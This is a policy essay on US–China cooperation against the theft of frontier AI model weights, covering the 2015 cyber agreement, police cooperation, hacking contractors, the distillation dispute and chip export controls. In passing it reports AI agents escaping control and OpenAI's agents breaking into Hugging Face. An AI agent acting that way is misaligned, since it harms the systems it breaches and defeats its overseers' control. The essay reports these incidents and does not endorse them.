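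The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so something else must explain at least part of it. One explanation is American pressure. US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, and US officials were preparing sanctions before the summit. Another is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit. China's civilian intelligence service may also have taken over the work and hidden it better from FireEye, which could count only the break-ins it detected.

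The lull didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month US prosecutors charged two men with breaking into companies that manage other companies' computers, and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. The trade war that began in 2018 may have removed Beijing's reason for restraint. Alternatively, Chinese agencies may have finished reorganising, or the thefts may never have stopped and American investigators may have become better at finding them.

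The timing suggests that pressure and reorganisation started the fall, although the agreement may have prolonged it. The agreement's procedures for investigating crime didn't last either. The ministerial dialogue met three times by the end of 2016 and a successor met in October 2017, but there is no public sign of a later meeting. For AI, the most troubling explanation would be that hackers got better at hiding, because a fall in detected break-ins means little if one undetected theft is enough to lose a model.

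### Drugs, fraud and fugitives

More recent police cooperation has produced arrests, though most of the figures come from China's Ministry of Public Security. In early May 2026, American investigators gave China information about two Chinese nationals suspected of supplying chemicals for synthetic drugs. Chinese police found a link to a case they were already investigating, merged the two investigations, and arrested 21 people in mid-August, according to China Daily's *FBI, Chinese police bust synthetic drug traffickers* (2026). US authorities had earlier arrested two American buyers.

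That took more than three months, which is fast enough to catch a supplier of chemicals but far too slow to seize a server before a gang copies its contents. However, the Chinese police already wanted the suspects for their own reasons, and they might well want to catch a gang that was attacking Chinese banks. In another operation, this time with an urgent target, Chinese authorities acted on American information in February 2025 to stop a boat in the South China Sea carrying nearly five tonnes of methamphetamine.

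In May 2026, Chinese, American and Emirati police raided nine fraud centres in Dubai and arrested 276 people, according to *China, US, UAE police carry out 1st joint operation in Dubai* (Gökce, 2026). The gangs had feigned love for their victims to talk them into fake cryptocurrency investments. The raids were a small part of China's campaign against fraud. By late September, cooperation with other countries, mostly in Asia, had led to the arrest and return of more than 20,000 suspects that year, according to *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (Xinhua, 2026).

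The United States and China have no extradition treaty, but they have still sent each other a few fugitives. Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026) reports that two suspects were sent to China and one to the United States in the first seven months of 2026. US immigration authorities returned one of the two, a suspected drug smuggler, to China in April. The other was wanted over the kidnapping and killing of Chinese citizens abroad, and the US process took about 21 months from his arrest to his return.

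Both countries gained from breaking up gangs that harmed their citizens, and China also received political and economic concessions for cooperating on drugs. China suspended that cooperation after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and it resumed in January 2024, after the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. In November 2025 the United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and China agreed to stop sending certain drug-making chemicals to North America. No comparable concession for cooperation against fraud is public, perhaps because both governments wanted those gangs stopped anyway.

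If a stolen model threatened both countries, their police might therefore cooperate without either government demanding much in return. But if Beijing thought the problem was mainly America's, it could reasonably ask for a concession, such as early access to fixes for software flaws. According to Global Times, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that cooperation on drugs and fraud could deepen on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

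### Hackers for hire

All of this is easier when both governments agree that the thief is an ordinary criminal. That can be hard to decide, as the case of i-Soon shows. i-Soon is a Shanghai company whose internal files leaked in February 2024. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight of its staff and two Chinese police officers. They alleged that the company charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it dealt with at least 43 offices of China's police and state security ministries. i-Soon allegedly carried out some break-ins on an office's orders and others on its own initiative, looking for an official buyer afterwards.

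A company working this way could steal model weights as a private criminal and sell them to an intelligence service a week later. The state would then have the model even though the thief was a non-state actor at the time of the theft.

An earlier American case mixed the two kinds of work even more. In 2020 prosecutors charged five Chinese hackers with break-ins at more than 100 organisations, some of which involved ransomware or theft from video-game companies. One of the men had allegedly boasted that his ties to the Ministry of State Security would protect him unless something very big happened. The ministry might withdraw any such protection from a hacker who stole a frontier model, or it might have wanted the model stolen.

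Indictments like these give investigators in other countries names and methods to look for, and they make it risky for the accused to travel, but they rarely lead to prison while the accused stay in China. They also reveal some of what American investigators know, and Beijing treats the indictments as political attacks.

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In 2022 it accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In December 2024 a Chinese cybersecurity centre said American intelligence had stolen trade secrets from a materials research institute and a large technology company. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, and later that year China accused the NSA of breaking into its national time service. Most of these claims are hard for outsiders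 to check, but they make it politically awkward for Chinese police to help with an American hacking investigation.

A dispute over who committed a theft can also halt an investigation. After the first ministerial meeting under the 2015 agreement, official Chinese media reported that the theft of millions of US government personnel records had been an ordinary crime, though American officials had privately blamed the Chinese state. Thieves can exploit this suspicion. Kyle Chan warns in the Brookings essays that a non-state group could make an attack on one country look as if it came from another.

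### Wording that does not depend on the thief's employer

An agreement that applies only to "non-state actors" leaves room for this dispute in every case. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, defines them as people or organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Under that definition, i-Soon might be a non-state actor when it hacked a target on its own initiative but not when it filled a government order. American investigators asking for help would seldom know whether a given break-in had been ordered.

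The 2015 agreement's promise not to "knowingly support" theft has a similar weakness, because the accuser has to show what officials knew. The part about activity emanating from a country's territory is a better model, since it applies regardless of who pays the hacker. Nuclear controls offer some support for this approach. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings essays, notes that these controls made governments responsible for regulating the institutions, companies and individuals in their own jurisdictions.

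Each government could promise to act when it received good technical evidence that a stolen copy of a covered model's weights was on a computer in its territory. It would have to disconnect the computer within a fixed time, preserve the records and make sure that nobody, including its own agencies, kept or used the copy. These duties would apply no matter who held the copy. The agreement could add that complying was not an admission of responsibility, so that a government could shut down an embarrassing contractor without having to say who the contractor had been working for.

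A government that wanted the stolen model could still claim it had looked and found nothing. A precise request can't prevent that, but it makes the lie harder to keep up. If Washington named a server being used to sell access to the model, and investigators posing as customers could still use it three days later, Beijing would have to explain why. The twice-yearly reviews planned in 2015 would be worth reviving, with a count of the requests each side had received and how long it took to act on them.

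A territorial rule also does nothing about copies in other countries, where a thief would have good reason to put them. The United States and China could promise to make joint requests to those countries' governments. A small country with a profitable data-centre business might ignore a request from one of them, but it would find it harder to refuse both. The Dubai raids suggest that police in a third country will act when the two ask together.

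## What stands in the way of the talks

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had met at Woodside, California. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems, while the Chinese wanted to complain about limits on what China could buy. Both sides have since raised more complaints.

### Geneva, May 2024

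American officials told reporters before the meeting that they expected no major deals and only wanted to lay the groundwork for later rounds, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. One official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that policies to protect American technology, such as the controls on AI chip exports that began in October 2022, were "not up for negotiation". A second official said one reason for going was that other countries would take American ideas about AI safety more seriously if Washington was seen discussing them with Beijing.

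Four people who attended the first US–China dialogue on AI told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In separate statements the next day, the Americans said they had raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese said they had objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, an Associated Press report published by PBS.

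Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations for the Chinese attitude. Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap", and they were also less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities, so the warnings seemed abstract to them. Mythos and this year's escaped agents should have helped a good deal if the obstacle was disbelief, but much less if it was suspicion of American motives. Chinese statements since the spring suggest that the disbelief has faded but that officials are still suspicious.

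Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. This may be too simple, because the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator as well as its foreign ministry. The Asia Society thinks generalists ran both delegations, and that this was the main reason the channel did not survive the change of president. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned a week after the meeting that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the US–China relationship.

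### The dispute over distillation

By 2026, Beijing had a complaint about chips and Washington had one about distillation, which American officials call theft even though it copies no weights.

On 23 April 2026, three weeks before the Beijing summit, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent a memo to government agencies. In it, he accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He named no company and did not claim that the Chinese government had approved the campaigns. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them defend themselves. A day earlier, a House of Representatives committee had approved a bill to publicly name those responsible and allow sanctions against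 them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

In a cable, the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing took intellectual property protection very seriously. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai saw Kratsios's memo as part of a new round of technology controls, and thought the real cause was American unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

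The summit went ahead, but the dispute sharpened in July. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 16 July, and on 21 July Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies, as Quartz (2026) reported. The next day Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had acquired advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Bessent then said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist. The Commerce Department was already investigating Chinese companies' access to chips, though an official told Schwartz that discussions about blacklisting Moonshot were only preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

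The Chinese Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry promised to defend China's interests against any real harm, but ended by calling for more dialogue on AI. Lohn, who is very worried about Chinese theft, also doubts that existing US law clearly forbids distillation, which strengthens the ministry's legal argument.

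Americans disagreed about sanctions too. Chinese models accounted for about 60 percent of US companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against the cheaper Chinese models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading American developers of wanting the government to remove their open-source competitors. Kratsios defended "legitimate" distillation as a way to make smaller models and objected only to large-scale, covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). As of September, the administration had taken no action against Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

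In a joint warning on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". The Straits Times reported that China called the accusation "groundless".

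Less than two weeks later, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the AI dialogue had begun. Accusations alone evidently did not stop the talks, but sanctions might. Paul Triolo had warned in July that Chinese retaliation for sanctions could end both the dialogue and the September summit, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how severely.

### What the Americans have published

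The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which counted 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, according to Defense One (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so such a campaign is hard to spot by checking accounts one at a time. Outsiders can't confirm it without Anthropic's records, which would show who controlled the accounts.

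The September warning lists which American models each of the six companies targeted and how they disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also concluded that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. This claim goes much further than saying that distillation took place, and the published volumes don't show whether it is true.

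If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 8 billion tokens, less than a tenth of one percent of the more than ten trillion that developers often use in the first stage of training. But a developer would normally use distilled answers later, to teach a nearly finished model to reason or write programs, when a fairly small number of good examples can make a big difference.

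The case against Kimi K3 has a similar difficulty. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June and withdrew it for a time after a US government order on 12 June. Moonshot published K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable's release. The Chinese Commerce Ministry cites the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt the charge. This is a good reason to doubt that Moonshot copied most of K3 from Fable, because a model that size takes a long time to build, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last few weeks of training. Kratsios said the government had information about this, but he did not publish it with his accusation.

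The public evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale is fairly good, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all complained of it and three government agencies agree. The evidence about how much the companies gained, and about the Chinese government's role, is weaker. Official "awareness" of the distillation could mean that officials ordered it, tolerated it, or only knew of it from news reports. A promise from Beijing to stop the practice would be worth most if officials had ordered it and least if they had only read about it.

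### Discussing theft with an alleged thief

An agreement against the theft of model weights would have to use a word like "theft", and the two governments now mean different things by it. If China signed a statement against stealing AI, American officials could immediately quote it against Moonshot. If the statement excluded distillation, Bessent would have to explain to Congress why he had left out the only kind of AI theft his government had publicly accused six Chinese companies of.

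Washington has the most reason to want better security at the very companies that stand accused. Moonshot and Alibaba built the two models that Bloomberg named as large enough to meet the size test in China's draft export rules. American experts could hardly give a company practical advice on guarding its servers while the US government was preparing sanctions against it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, and the Asia Society expects the listing to make the academy's participation in the talks awkward.

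Chinese suspicion has grown as well. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University, describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and how Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. If Washington asked for help recovering stolen Claude weights, it would be asking Beijing to protect a company that Chinese institutions accuse of making insecure software.

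Companies themselves are often more practical. When OpenAI's agents broke into the American company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.AI to contain the attack, because the safeguards on closed American models hindered its response. In September the US agencies named Z.AI as one of the six.

The best way around the dispute is probably a narrow definition that covers only the unauthorised copying of weights from a developer's computers. The agreement could also state that it did not affect either government's position on distillation. Washington would give up little, since developers could still ban accounts that distil their models. This would follow the Center for American Progress's advice that the two sides not spend all their time on distillation and export controls.

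Export controls are hard to keep separate from the AI dialogue, however. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, would leave them to the economic talks, where the two countries already discuss them. But the AI dialogue is part of those talks, under the same two leaders. To keep the subjects apart, the dialogue would need at least its own working group, with members who did not also negotiate tariffs and chips.

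### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tried to close a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting abroad the best Nvidia chips, which they could not legally buy. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Suppliers also need a licence to sell such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on.

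The rule could hurt Chinese developers considerably. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The rule does almost nothing about criminals, since 330 chips are enough for about 41 eight-chip servers, each of which can run a stolen one-terabyte model.

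China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The ministry also accused Washington of breaking an understanding between the two countries. The Business Times describes the understanding as a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials thought China was already not keeping its side, because shipments of rare earth magnets were smaller and slower than they expected.

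According to a Reuters report, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. But the timing of the rule may have had more to do with US domestic politics than with the Shenzhen meeting. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted by Global Times, also blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments.

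The Commerce Department wrote the rule, the newest restriction on Chinese AI, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Politico reported that Bessent had pushed it through. This is unfortunate for the AI talks because Bessent is also supposed to persuade Beijing that AI security is a shared interest. There has been no public word on the AI session reportedly planned for late November. The rule is a plausible reason for a delay, but nothing public connects the two.

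Xiao proposes avoiding new sanctions and technology restrictions immediately before a session. A two-week quiet period would have covered both the September warning and the November rule. If the talks took place a few times a year, this would constrain Washington little, since officials could still issue the same rules two weeks later. The quiet period would need an exception for emergencies, and Beijing would have to observe it too. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies would also have to coordinate their calendars, which they don't seem to have done in November.

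### Narrow cooperation now

MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to start with a small technical exchange. Experts from each country would regularly explain how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and how they reduce the dangers they find. Neither country would have to do anything in return. They call this approach "parallel", a term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. They think each president promised human control of these weapons because he thought it sensible, and the negotiators had to settle only when and where to say so.

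They would keep chip controls, limits on open-weight models and Chinese access to American models out of the discussion, because they expect any attempt to trade one for another to turn the talks back into the kind of meeting that failed in Geneva.

Some former officials favour talks as a way to learn about China's plans and weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that talking is how Americans get "visibility into where China is going". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking why anyone would give up the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument is persuasive in Washington, but in Beijing it confirms opponents' suspicion that the US would use the talks against China.

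Kimmel asked 13 experts from his own contacts and referrals to rate twelve possible subjects for the dialogue. Seven had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined the chance of progress with the importance of each subject, risks from non-state actors ranked among the top subjects. The sample is tiny, but even people who had seen negotiations fail saw some promise in repairing software together, which would leave a stolen model fewer flaws to exploit.

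Few people in this debate have said what would change their minds, so tests of their views have to be drawn from their arguments. The case for narrow cooperation rests on the assumption that experts can discuss technical risks while their governments fight over chips. If both countries sent qualified people to several meetings and every meeting still turned into an argument about sanctions, that assumption would look wrong. If Chinese developers used what they learned in the talks to build stronger models, the claim that the talks are safe for the United States would also look wrong.

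### Protecting American models first

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead over China as large as possible. He doesn't think this would "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as hoping for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development, with "modest constraints" on American abilities. In that respect he wants more from the talks than they do, and he would rely on American strength to get it. Like them, he would keep export controls out of the discussion.

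Lohn is more pessimistic about restraint. In his April testimony, he recalled the optimism that followed the 2015 cyber agreement and said he heard less of it today. He argued that China's reasons for stealing American AI, once limited, are growing. The best models are now useful for hacking, and their developers hold lists of thousands of unrepaired software flaws. Because Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Theft could also help Chinese companies undercut American ones abroad.

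Lohn accepts that Beijing does not want all the American technology it could have. China blocks American AI services and, as of April, had not bought the American chips it was newly allowed to buy. He thinks China is mainly trying to spread cheap, good-enough models around the world, while American companies race to build the most capable ones. He mostly recommends domestic measures, such as having Congress demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before it gives them energy, financing or relief from regulation.

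Kimmel describes a more general argument for expecting little from the talks, although he doesn't accept its conclusion. The argument is that China has little reason to give anything up, and that long negotiations suit whichever government prefers things as they are. Either government could also want the talks mainly for appearances. Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI might mean AI that is safe for users, or AI that foreigners can't influence.

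The strongest evidence against this group's view would be China acting against its own interests. For example, it might prosecute one of its own contractors for stealing an American model, or report a theft that embarrassed a Chinese company. A fall in detected break-ins would be much less convincing, because the fall after the 2015 agreement had many possible explanations. The priority on American models would also look mistaken if criminals attacked American hospitals with weights stolen from a poorly guarded Chinese company, because better security at Anthropic would not have stopped them.

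Lohn's point about Mythos suggests how this group could benefit from talks. If curiosity is one reason to steal a model, a developer could reduce that curiosity by giving Beijing a summary of the model's test results. China would still have other reasons to steal the model, but sharing a summary would be far less risky than giving China access to it.

### Cooperation on equal terms

In a late August post, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set out two conditions that many observers took as Beijing's own: that the talks distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition, and that the United States first show that any rules bind its own companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked for independent audits. The Center for American Progress, which quotes the post, also mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm.

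Chinese scholars are mostly less combative than CCTV. Qi Haotian, alongside American experts, wrote about the danger from non-state groups in the Brookings essays. Xiao thinks the clearest opportunity for early cooperation is in dealing with the misuse of AI by such groups, and suggests that the two governments draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks. She also criticises her own government for demanding substantive technical talks without publishing a clear agenda for them. Her colleague Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that an alert system would require the two countries to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

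Officials and scholars agree that cooperation should not hold back Chinese AI. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity with the United States instead of negotiating while behind. A country that is behind has a reason to refuse a freeze on development, but protecting weights does not require one. Moonshot could meet a strict security standard and still train any model it liked, so protection against theft is an easier subject for Beijing than a pause in development.

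The demand for equal rules is also closer to being met than CCTV suggested. The Center for American Progress points out that Washington has already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, and that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes going further by having a neutral body write common safety standards and auditors test every model against them, wherever it came from. Cloud companies and download sites would host only models that pass. His standards concern dangerous abilities, but auditors could also check the security of closed models against common standards.

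Chinese officials who believe that Washington's security concerns are a cover for containing China would have reason to reconsider if Washington accepted a rule that burdened American companies and gave them no advantage over Chinese ones. China's Commerce Ministry complains that the distillation accusations lack "any actual evidence", which implies that evidence should matter, but it hasn't said what kind it would accept.

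All three positions leave room for talks about criminals and terrorists, so they overlap more than their supporters' language suggests. They conflict mainly over what it means to keep chip controls out of the AI dialogue. In McGuire's view and in the Brookings paper, the controls continue while experts discuss safety. Beijing sees that arrangement as ignoring its main complaint, and each new restriction looks to it like proof that the safety talks are insincere. A quiet period would reduce that conflict but not resolve it.

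### Agencies with knowledge and agencies with power

Even if relations improved, the US and China would have trouble deciding whom to send to the talks. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know how to test advanced models have little power over them and those with power lack that expertise. The table shows where the main responsibilities lie. Its last row is an inference from the agencies' ordinary work.

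| Responsibility | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the dialogue | Treasury, under Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng, through the trade consultations |
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Controlling release | Voluntary reviews, plus export controls | Cyberspace Administration, through registration and security assessments |
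| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Dealing with theft | FBI, CISA and NSA | Ministries of Public Security and State Security |

CAISI has the US government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models, but it can only make recommendations, and its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, although an assessment of Kimi K3 that it did jointly with the British appeared in July.

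The Treasury has the president's confidence, but Bessent's small staff has little background in AI. The executive order of June 2026 also complicates the talks because it requires security agencies to set a classified benchmark for which models count as dangerous. American officials therefore couldn't easily tell their Chinese counterparts where the threshold lies.

In China the Cyberspace Administration can hold up a model's release, but it mainly deals with online content and data. The foreign ministry depends on outside scholars for technical advice. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, though several of its members do. The Asia Society considers Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, a person to watch because he helps oversee national security and the internet. Someone like Cai could get the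 agencies to act together, but his presence would also make the talks more political.

Choosing who should attend is especially hard for talks on weight theft. The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security probably know the most about how a skilled attacker would steal a model, partly because their own staff break into foreign computers. But neither government will want the other's spies in a meeting about its companies' defences. Police and civilian cybersecurity officials would be safer choices, even if they know less.

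The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over one to two years, with technical exchanges between experts, political oversight above them and a few narrow measures on risks that both sides recognise. It sees biological and nuclear misuse as a promising place to start, because accusations of Chinese hacking complicate talks on cyberattack. Starting there could still help prevent cyberattacks, which are the main reason for guarding weights. A model that is dangerous in both biology and cyberattack has only one set of weights, so an agreement to protect it from terrorists who want a pathogen would also protect it from gangs that want to attack banks.

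Xiao would start smaller, by having each government name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build on them later. This could happen before either country had sorted out its institutions, and it would show each government which of its own agencies considered themselves in charge.

### Companies without a seat

OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Alibaba hold the weights that an agreement would protect, but they have no agreed role in the talks. Manoj Harjani of RSIS told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. Governments could promise security measures that don't suit the companies' systems, or agree to report thefts that no company has a duty to disclose.

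Some of the companies' interests conflict with an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. His company would benefit from sanctions on Moonshot and is also one of the main sources of evidence against it. That evidence may still be true, but American officials should check a company's account before repeating it to Beijing, and Chinese officials should do the same with their own developers' denials.

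Washington reportedly considered asking American and Chinese developers to police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Companies can often act faster than governments, and a developer that found a new attack method could warn its rivals within hours. But no developer will freely describe a weakness to a competitor it accuses of stealing, and lawyers on both sides would worry about export controls and state secrets.

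Kimmel suggests that Washington take the easy first step of inviting public comments on AI, as it did for its new trade board with China after the May summit. Companies, scientists and safety groups could say which protections would work only if both countries adopted them, and what warning signs they have seen.

Written comments won't be enough once the two sides discuss actual security measures. The Asia Society wants a regular way for the developers, the Frontier Model Forum (their industry body) and the Chinese safety association to contribute. The forum and the association could collect their members' advice on weight security and remove anything that identified a particular company's defences. Officials would still make the decisions, but a company's security chief could tell them beforehand if a proposed rule was impossible to follow. Companies that Washington had sanctioned would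 be the hardest to include, though their weights might need guarding most.
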